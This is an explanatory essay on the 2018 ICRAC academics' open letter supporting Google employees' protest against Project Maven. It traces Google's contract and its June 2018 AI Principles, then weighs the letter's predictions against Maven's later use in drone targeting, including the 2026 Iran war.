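# The 2018 ICRAC Academics' Letter Against Google's Work on Project Maven

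## What was Project Maven, and why did Google employees oppose it?

In May 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers that seeks limits on robot weapons, published an open letter from academics. They backed a protest by thousands of Google employees who wanted the company to leave Project Maven. This US Defense Department program uses machine learning to find objects of interest in drone footage. The letter had 1,179 signatures by 25 June 2018. That month Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract and published AI Principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 and entered a classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026.

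### The software and its users

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor conceived the program and ran it until 2021. American drones were recording more video than human analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to watch some of it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the program, describes the demonstration that impressed Work. A colleague of Cukor's had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object came into view.

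In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work first assigned the team to automate some of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team would organize the labeling of training data, find the computing power, and fit the algorithms into existing military programs in 90-day cycles. If that went well, Work wrote, similar technology would follow in other areas of defense intelligence.

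Cukor gave more detail at a technology conference that summer. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the first algorithms would look for 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but in the same talk spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

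The software marked objects in drone video that it classified as cars, buildings or people. An analyst then looked at the marked images and judged whether the labels were right and whether the objects mattered. This check, made before anyone acts on what the software has flagged, is called human review.

The team met Work's deadline by deploying algorithms in Somalia before the end of 2017, but according to Kraus's summary of Manson's account, the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Results improved after a contractor helped. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had earlier reported strong praise from military intelligence users, so experiences may have differed between units. Manson's account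 is probably more reliable because it draws on hundreds of interviews and benefits from hindsight. With so many errors, the value of human review depended on how closely analysts checked the detections.

Maven did not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. It carried no weapon, and its output could lead to a strike only through human decisions. That output could still help someone choose a target. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Maven let the department track individuals as they came and went from different locations. Software that logs who visits a building, and when, could help supply the information used for signature strikes, which target people for their pattern of behavior rather than their known identity.

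### Google's contract

Cukor had told the conference that the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners. Google won its contract in September 2017. The Intercept later reported that the contract was to run for 18 months, until March 2019.

Google worked with the Pentagon indirectly, through a Northern Virginia technology staffing company called ECS Federal, and this arrangement hid its role from the public, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). Google did not announce its work. The terms ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed, according to a message from a member of Google's defense sales team, reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

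An internal timeline, which The Intercept also obtained, describes some of the work. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited a Google lab and met 50 members of the project team. The next week a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software and start testing it in June 2018. Google's engineers kept refining the product with the military, including its user interface. They focused on detecting and classifying objects, with some limited tracking, and were considering how to handle harder uses that the customer had raised.

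Google already had a connection to Maven through Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until early 2018. Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and the board's members advised on Maven.

### Disclosure and Google's defense

Most Google staff outside the cloud unit didn't know about the contract until February 2018, five months after the company signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Some engineers inside the unit were already uneasy about military work in general. Earlier in 2018, a group of them refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts. Colleagues came to call these engineers the Group of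 Nine, and current and former employees told Bloomberg News that their refusal was a catalyst for the larger protests.

In late February 2018, someone shared information about Maven on an internal Google mailing list, and an argument spread through the company. Some employees were outraged that Google would offer its resources for drone surveillance. Others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning. Conger and Cameron broke the story on 6 March, and The Intercept reported ECS Federal's role the same day. The Pentagon would not discuss its contractors.

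A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company's work on Maven was a pilot project in which it supplied open-source programming tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. The technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", the spokesperson said, adding that military use of machine learning raised "valid concerns" and that Google was developing policies and safeguards. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, assured staff that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons. She put the contract's value at $9 million, a figure that the leaked emails later contradicted. By April the company had added that the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work.

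Google's point about human review matched the Pentagon's own description of Maven. Its point about open-source software was true, but it left out the months that Google's engineers had spent adapting the product for Air Force analysts. The open-source point also weakened the protesters' case because, as Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) pointed out, the military could go on using open-source software even if Google took no money and gave no technical help.

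The term "non-offensive" could describe what Google had agreed to build, but hardly everything the military might do with the results, which was the employees' main complaint. The Intercept reported that Google's team was developing tools to help analysts interpret drone imagery and so "better target bombing strikes" against ISIS. The Pentagon had announced in 2017 that intelligence analysts had used Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East. That software was probably not Google's, since the company's timeline put the first tests by operational users in June 2018. But Kraus notes that Google's algorithms later supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

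### The employees' letter

The employees made their case in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which circulated inside the company. It became public on 4 April 2018, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers. Global News published the full text in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*.

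The signatories made two demands:

1. Google should cancel Project Maven immediately.
2. Google should write, publish and enforce a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

A permanent ban on warfare technology would have cost Google far more than one pilot project. The company was then a leading contender for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and Greene had put government contracts at the center of her strategy. The employees did not define "warfare technology", so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered cloud services for the military.

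The employees responded that Greene's promise not to fly drones or launch weapons excluded only a narrow set of direct uses. Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it for those tasks after delivery. They argued that Google therefore could not hand its moral responsibility to a third party. They also rejected Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as a justification, saying that Google's history and its direct reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. Much of the letter concerned the company's own interests. The employees warned that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent when it was already struggling to keep the public's trust.

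The argument about delivery is the strongest of these because it holds even if everything Google said about the contract was accurate. Later events support it. According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them, and this stopped only when Apple bought that company in early 2020.

Google said that most of the signatures came in before it had a chance to explain the project, according to 9to5Google's *Googler petition asks Sundar Pichai to end AI project involving military drones*. Employees kept signing after it had explained. The count stood at nearly 4,000 in mid-May and passed 4,000 soon afterwards, which Bloomberg News put at roughly 5 percent of full-time staff. *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018), which celebrated the campaign, put the count at nearly 5,000, but more sources support the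 lower figure.

### The resignations

Greene and others at Google held several sessions to debate Maven, with speakers for and against. Google had also promised staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but no policy had appeared by mid-May. Outside Google, the Tech Workers Coalition had started its own petition in April, which asked Google to abandon Maven and asked other large technology companies to refuse Defense Department work.

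On 14 May 2018 Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Tarnoff wrote that dozens resigned, but Gizmodo had interviewed several of the departing employees, and multiple sources had told it the contents of an internal document that gathered the employees' reasons. Although they were a tiny share of Google's workforce, these were the first known mass resignations at the company over one of its business decisions.

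Beyond their concerns about drones, some employees believed that humans, not algorithms, should do work that might end in someone's death, and some thought Google should stay out of military work altogether. Many complained about how executives had handled the matter, saying that leaders had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen to objections. One said that the ethical questions "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and its internal troubles over diversity were also among their reasons. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who worked at Google from 2011 to April 2018, told Bloomberg News that management seemed surprised by the reaction once it shared more about the program.

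In mid-May, then, the protest had produced debates and departures but no change in the contract, which Google was still defending.

### ICRAC and the campaign for a treaty

Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded ICRAC in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. They came from robotics, physics, bioethics and philosophy. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots, including limits on remotely controlled armed drones and a ban on armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". At a workshop in Berlin the following year, a majority of participants endorsed a longer statement, which held that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force, with some exceptions where automation in weapons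 had long been customary.

ICRAC describes its members as academics and other experts in fields from computer science and robotics to international law, political science and ethics. It helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) announced that the association had achieved the first part of its mission, starting an international discussion. A treaty has been much harder to achieve, and Kraus writes that after more than a decade of effort at the United Nations, governments have not even reached a consensus on what "autonomy" means.

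Google was a natural company for these campaigners to approach because some of its best-known researchers already supported their cause. In July 2015 the research director Peter Norvig, the AI chief Jeff Dean and the scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter that called for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, also signed it. A year later DeepMind told a British parliamentary committee that it supported a treaty banning such weapons.

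The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to the heads of Google and Alphabet on 12 March 2018, six days after the first press reports on Maven. It asked them to commit never to work on fully autonomous weapons and to publicly support a ban. *Google, other companies must endorse ban* explained that Maven worried the Campaign, even with human review, because software that identifies objects could quickly become software that identifies targets, and a machine would then determine whom or what to attack. In April, Google sent the Campaign a statement that repeated its defense of Maven. When the Campaign published its appeal in May, neither Google nor Alphabet had taken a position on autonomy in weapons.

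## What did the academics' letter argue, and how have its arguments held up?

Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote the academics' letter. Suchman was a professor of science and technology studies at Lancaster University in England, Irani taught communication at the University of California, San Diego, and Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, taught media studies at The New School in New York. They addressed four executives: Larry Page, the chief executive of Alphabet; Sundar Pichai; Diane Greene; and Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. In ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, they asked Google and Alphabet to do three things:

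1. End the Project Maven contract.
2. Develop no military technologies, and keep the personal data Google had collected out of military operations.
3. Take no part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons, and support efforts to ban them.

The academics' letter presented the commitment on personal data as one the employees also wanted, but the employees' letter had not asked for it. The demand about autonomous weapons was ICRAC's own cause.

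### The signatories

The letter had more than 90 signatures on 14 May 2018, nearly 300 on 15 May, over 700 on 16 May and 1,179 by 25 June. Some web pages date the letter to April, probably because the employees' letter became public that month. Antonio Casilli, a professor in Paris and an early signatory, recalled in *An open letter to tell Google* (casilli.fr, 2018) that Irani had invited him to sign, so at least some of the early signatories were recruited through personal contacts.

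ICRAC's page shows the first 100 signatories with their fields. About 30 worked in computing, AI or robotics, and another dozen in information studies or informatics. Just over half came from the social sciences, media studies, the humanities and law, with anthropology and communication especially common. The computing group included Yoshua Bengio, who directed Montreal's main AI institute, and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. The others included the linguist Noam Chomsky and the sociologist Anthony Giddens. A few signatories were not academics, including one who gave his job as senior intelligence analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. These 100 may not be typical of the other 1,079, since the letter's authors are listed first, followed by many well-known names.

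The mix of signatories suited the letter, which was partly about the law and politics of drone strikes and partly about where the technology would lead. The computer scientists had relevant expertise on the technology, though none of them could see what Google was building.

### The letter's arguments

Suchman, Irani and Asaro argued that Maven implicated Google in targeted killing, including signature strikes. They cited two United Nations special rapporteurs who had questioned whether these operations were legal under international law, and legal scholars who had discussed their legality under US law. They also objected to how the military identified its targets, most notoriously by classing all adult men as militants. Solving these problems, they wrote, would take more accountability to international institutions and a better understanding of events on the ground, not more accurate image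 analysis.

This argument would apply even to software that labeled every object correctly. How much blame it put on Google depended on how much Maven's output was used in strikes, which outsiders could not know in May 2018. The letter relied on reporting by the news site Defense One, which described trials with a small surveillance drone and plans to move on to the larger Predator and Reaper drones, and eventually to a camera system that could watch entire towns.

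The letter also acknowledged that human analysts were still reviewing Maven's output, but predicted that commanders would come to see the algorithms as reliable and find it "tempting to attenuate or even remove human review and oversight". The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones, and the letter said it was "just a short step" from there to letting drones kill without human supervision. That last step is the weak point in the argument, because somebody has to choose to build and authorize a weapon that attacks on its own, whereas review can weaken gradually without anyone deciding that it should.

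The letter was more tentative about personal data. It expressed concern that Google's records of people's everyday lives might one day be combined with military surveillance data and contribute to targeted killing. It offered no evidence that Google intended this, and said only that it would betray users' trust and endanger their lives if it happened.

The letter's last argument was about who gets to decide whether Google does military work. Google had users all over the world, yet it had entered military work for one country without any public debate, at home or abroad. The letter described Google's possible Pentagon contracts, and those that Microsoft and Amazon already had, as "a dangerous alliance" between companies holding the world's personal data and a single country's armed forces. It argued that Google's global reach gave the company obligations to people outside the United States.

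Suchman, Irani and Asaro made the case in the Guardian on 16 May, in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*. They opened by asking whether a global company should "bolster one country's military dominance", and they linked the letter to the resignations that Gizmodo had reported two days earlier. They also widened the argument about data by suggesting, without giving evidence, that the AI Google supplied to the Pentagon might itself be "built in part on the personal data that Google collects". If so, users' data would have contributed to Maven even if no analyst ever saw anyone's email. Their opening summary of what they wanted covered Maven, personal data and autonomous weapons but, unlike the letter, not military technology in general.

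### The case for working with the military

Google defended its work as limited and "non-offensive", but the academics pointed out in the letter that the company was providing engineers and expertise as well as open-source software. Google did not answer their prediction by describing its current contract, since they had already granted that people were checking the images. The company could fairly object, though, that the academics were holding it responsible for decisions the Pentagon had not yet made.

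Major ML Cavanaugh, a fellow at West Point's Modern War Institute, defended the partnership in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that Silicon Valley and the US military had shared interests. He wrote that wars are fought with information, so the leading technology companies will inevitably be drawn into them, and that Google could already be said to be at war because YouTube hosted combat footage. He expected Silicon Valley to produce the next transformational weapons, as earlier wars had produced tanks and radar. Cavanaugh was answering the employees, and his argument is weaker against the academics. They denied that a company with users in nearly every country shares the interests of one country's military, and even if companies are likely to be drawn into wars, that does not show which work they should accept.

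A better argument for partnership is that AI could save lives. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor wanted to reduce the mistakes in which US forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. If better software did that, a boycott by the most capable companies could lead to more of these deaths. The academics' point about accuracy only partly answers this. Better image analysis can't make an unlawful strike lawful, but it might prevent a mistaken one.

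### Targeting after Google left

Other companies continued the work on Maven after Google left, though Cukor had wanted Google more than any other company. He had hoped it would provide both the algorithms and a display that Manson describes as a kind of Google Earth for war. When Google decided to leave, he turned to Palantir, a data analysis company he had known since 2009. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recounts that Palantir spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence from many sources onto one screen. Amazon and Microsoft also worked on Maven, and by the time of Manson's book the system drew on more than 150 data feeds and the work of over 50 companies.

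The academics were right that Maven was about targeting. Officials publicly denied this at the time, but Manson found that Cukor and his backers had intended from the start to use AI to help target people and objects. She told Hendrix that the team had also tried early on to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles, and that the campaigners' worries were "well-founded". Her evidence is strong here because much of it comes from people who built and supported the program, including Cukor, whom she spoke with weekly for a year.

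By the time the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Maven was doing far more than labeling objects. It suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven also identified the unit best placed to attack, recommended munitions and routes, and used damage reports to produce new target lists within minutes. Part of this relied on Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, which the Pentagon had added to Maven in late 2024.

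An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and that language models had raised it to five thousand. In Iran, US forces actually hit fewer, about a thousand in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped US forces hit the 13,000, but Manson notes that the first day's pace need not have been due to AI. The growth in Maven's use is clearer, as another official told the same conference that it had gone from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September.

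The evidence on individual strikes is thinner. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi 2026), describes a strike during the October 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers going home from work. The US military rejected his claim. According to Kraus, Maven was still using Google's algorithms then, but it is unclear whether they detected this vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the strike closely fits the academics' fear, because people decided to attack after software had drawn their attention to the wrong vehicle.

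Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, one of the first places the military used it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures for the two years before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
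| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but this can't be attributed to Maven. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before the software arrived, which changed the standard that strikes had to meet. Operators there had also stopped using the first algorithms for a time. The figures don't support the claim that AI made strikes more precise, or show that it made them worse.

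### Whether people still decide

The academics feared that the military might remove human review from Maven. There is no public evidence that it has, and commanders still approve strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, said in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". A former senior defense official told the Post that legal advisers review each proposed target and that a three-star commander usually gives approval. Manson also found that the commander makes the final decision to hit a target.

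Maven has reduced the human role before that point. The developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points at which people took part in a decision that could lead to an attack. Manson found that computers were replacing people at three of them and that a human was becoming a supervisor at another. She reported this in 2023 and 2024, before the Pentagon had fully integrated language models, so the human role may have shrunk further. She also points out that Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop, despite what officials often say. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean little more than supervision.

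The worst known targeting failure of the Iran war shows that formal approval guarantees little. On the first day, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 175 people, many of them children, according to Iranian state media. The building had once belonged to a naval base but had been walled off since 2015. Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who said that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images, and that the site had probably been on a list compiled over decades. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The explanation of human error is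 therefore better supported, and Albergotti argues that AI might have caught the mistake, which human review missed on either account.

Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale. The academics had predicted a different problem, that commanders would relax review because they trusted the software. Here, the volume of targets may have left people too little time to check them. The two problems can reinforce each other. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a warning from Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on the machine. It also reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough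 to ensure control. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, has also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Autonomous weapons have taken longer to develop than the letter's "short step" implied. Manson learned of efforts to train Maven's algorithms to recognize Chinese warships and to install the algorithms on cheap attack drones for a possible war over Taiwan. The work went poorly. Sea spray on a lens could make the software lose track of a ship, and the drone makers preferred their own computer vision. But Manson also reports that at least two secret systems, one in the air and one in the water, now include AI targeting and could find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. These systems support the academics' view of where the technology was heading, but there is no public evidence that the military has used either one this way.

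Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to take humans out of the process altogether. That may be true of Maven's current users, but Robert Work, who founded the program, told Manson that for him AI had always been about the pursuit of autonomy. The Pentagon's plans now also favor autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall of 2026, and in December Vincent (2026) reported on an internal memo to move it forward in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It is hard to predict how much human control such a command would keep, partly because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

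### Users' data and public accountability

Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that Google's user data went into Maven, either directly or through the training of its models. Google said the drone data was unclassified, but that does not show how the company had trained the underlying technology.

The more general worry, that civilians' digital traces would become military intelligence, has some support. During the war in Ukraine, Maven took in social media posts, including the public's videos of missile explosions, and the US military used them to judge local morale and decide where its help would matter most. Manson distinguishes this from picking targets. The posts were also public, unlike the emails and location records that concerned the academics.

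The academics' objection to a global company serving one country's military is moral, so Maven's record can't prove or refute it. The facts behind it have changed somewhat, because NATO began using a version of the Maven Smart System in spring 2025 and ten of its members were seeking it for their own forces that October. The academics' complaint about missing public accountability has held up better. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted remains classified, and the Pentagon never released the results of its second review of the attack on Barakat and his friends. Supporters of the system told Manson that it could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, which would let investigators trace how a decision was made, but the public cannot see those records.

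## What did Google concede in June 2018, and how much was the letter's doing?

On Friday 1 June 2018, 18 days after the academics' letter came out, Diane Greene told Google Cloud staff at their weekly meeting, known as Weather Report, that the company would let its Maven contract lapse in March 2019 but keep working on the program until then. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), she said, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract", and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

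Gizmodo broke the news and reported more of Greene's remarks. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) relays that account, in which Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had made the original decision when it was seeking military work more aggressively.

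Accounts differ on how far the promise went. That afternoon the organizers of the employees' letter told its signatories by email that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). But several people told The Intercept that the company had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. Both accounts could be true, since nobody had defined "similar". Either way, the employees did not get the immediate cancellation they had asked for, as the Gizmodo reporter Kate Conger pointed out in PBS News Hour's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon's Project Maven account*.

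### What Google gave up

Greene's remark about the 18 months made the decision sound like the ordinary end of a short contract, but Google's emails suggest that it had expected a much longer relationship. In a September 2017 email that The Intercept later obtained, Aileen Black of the defense sales team told colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the program grew. Greene had told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

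The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue. But Black's wording, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", could also mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole program, which Google would have shared with other contractors. The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) put Google's 2017 revenue at $110 billion, so even if Google had received the full $250 million, it would have been only about 0.2 percent of that.

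Maven mattered more to Google as a way into larger contracts. Black told colleagues that it was "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless". Two big cloud contracts were coming up, JEDI and one for email and office software worth up to $8 billion.

Google stayed in both competitions in June 2018. BNN Bloomberg reported that its chances were already slim because Microsoft, IBM and Oracle had more experience with the older systems that large agencies use. The protests hurt its chances further. In April, a senior defense official had described Google's internal ambivalence as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. Google gave up a probable follow-on contract and lost some goodwill at the Pentagon, but it could still compete for the largest contracts.

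### The AI Principles

On 7 June Google published its AI Principles in a post by Sundar Pichai. The post set out seven objectives, among them that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be accountable to people. It then named four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
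2. Weapons, along with any other technology that has as its "principal purpose or implementation" causing or directly facilitating injury to people.
3. AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", whether it collects the information or makes use of it.
4. Technologies with a purpose that contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Pichai added that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". An undated PDF edition, Google's *AI Principles*, repeats the four exclusions and says that the list "may evolve".

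Only the second exclusion came close to a flat ban, and its wording left a gap for a program like Maven. Software that finds vehicles in drone video can help someone attack a vehicle, but Google could say that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. One of the seven objectives partly covered this gap by committing Google to consider how easily others could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether the company was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. Both considerations would have counted against Maven, but Google promised only to weigh them.

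The surveillance clause was even looser. Peter Asaro, who wrote the academics' letter with two others, told Gizmodo that international norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance were "all contested and debated in the international sphere". He said that, on some readings, the clause should have led Google to reject Maven. Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, which carried his comments, also described internal emails in which a Google employee working on Maven said the company would try to provide a "Google-earth-like" surveillance system. The surveillance clause is therefore at least as important as the weapons clause in judging whether Maven fit Google's principles.

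Asaro praised the commitments to social benefit, privacy, accountability and avoiding bias, and he had already welcomed Google's departure from Maven because it would slow a possible arms race in autonomous weapons. But he wanted more public transparency and support for a ban at the United Nations, and said that how Google applied the principles would matter more than the statement. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the principles well thought-out on most fronts. He too disliked the surveillance clause, and he wanted independent reviewers to check that Google was following its own rules. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 was harsher, and in *Google* it called the language vague and the list of excluded applications ill-defined.

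Google's employees were divided over the principles. One told Gizmodo they were "a hollow PR statement", while another thought they were a good start. Several said the principles did too little to hold the company accountable, and complained that Google had not explicitly committed to international human rights law. The fourth exclusion mentions human rights, but it covers only technologies whose purpose violates them, so it would not cover a tool that someone else misuses.

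Employees also doubted that the principles would stop Google from taking another contract like Maven. Rasha Abdul Rahim, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles* that Google had no excuse for not canceling Maven at once if it broke the principles, and that the principles must have "fundamental loopholes" if Maven complied with them.

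Greene had given a partial answer on the day the principles came out. She wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and was working with its customer to finish the job in a way "consistent with our AI principles". Greene evidently believed that Google could work on Maven for nine more months without breaking its new rules. On Abdul Rahim's reasoning, that points to loopholes, though a company can have good reasons to complete a contract that it would no longer sign. Greene also acknowledged that Google "can not control all downstream uses of our technology", which was close to what the employees had been arguing since the spring.

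### The concessions and the three demands

The academics' first demand was that Google end its Maven contract. Google partly met this demand by declining to renew the contract. But Greene explicitly refused to cancel it, so Google's engineers could keep improving the software until March 2019. The refusal mattered because Air Force analysts were not due to start testing the software until June 2018.

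Google refused most of the second demand, which was to develop no military technologies and to keep users' personal data out of military operations. Pichai ruled out weapons but named five kinds of military work that Google would continue. He did not mention military use of personal data. One of the seven objectives promised notice, consent and control over how Google's AI used people's data, but it was a general privacy statement with nothing about armed forces.

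The third demand was that Google take no part in autonomous weapons and support a ban on them. Google largely met the first part, because its pledge covered every kind of weapon, whether or not a person decided on each attack. But the academics had asked Google not to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of autonomous weapons, and Google promised only not to design or deploy AI for weapons. A customer could still have built an autonomous weapon with Google's general-purpose software. Google did nothing to support a ban. Asaro said that without such support, the company would have to be more open about the systems it built, or the public would be left relying on conscientious employees.

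### How much the letter contributed

Google's employees almost certainly had more influence on both concessions than the academics did. The employees' letter had been public for nearly six weeks when the academics published theirs, and Google had already begun to respond. In March a spokesperson said the company was working on policies and safeguards. At a staff meeting in April, Greene said Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, according to Fortune (2018), which cited the news site Defense One. Greene also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without such guidelines.

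In June Greene wrote that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract. That may be true, but the company signed anyway and published no principles for nine months, until after the protests. This history suggests that pressure at least sped them up, but most of the pressure from staff came before the academics' letter. The employees' letter already had most of its signatures when the academics went public. Business Insider reported that Tyler Breisacher, one of those who resigned, left on 20 April. The other resignations that Gizmodo described were also under way before the academics' letter appeared.

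Most reports of the decision credited the employees. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) said Google was "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) called the decision a response to internal protest, and *Clash of cultures*, a commentary in the defense trade publication C4ISRNET, attributed it to fear of a mass exodus. These reports may understate outside pressure, since many of the reporters' sources worked at Google. The organizers also had reasons to claim the victory. In their email of 1 June, they wrote "We demonstrated that employees have a voice" and urged staff to make sure they had a say in how Google enforced its principles.

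Later accounts agree with the early ones. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a retrospective, attributes the retreat to the staff. It quotes Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, as saying that Google then cracked down on internal communication by closing its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. If she is right about the motive, executives saw staff organizing as the main threat.

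Some accounts also mention the academics. Just before the decision, Business Insider listed them among Google's critics, and The Intercept named their letter alongside the resignations and the employees' letter when describing the growing pressure on the company. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) referred more loosely to pressure from "employees and others". This coverage shows that reporters had noticed the letter, but not that it influenced anyone at Google. Antonio Casilli, who had signed it, wrote that Google released its principles "following our joint action", which gives the order of events but is little evidence that the letter contributed to the release.

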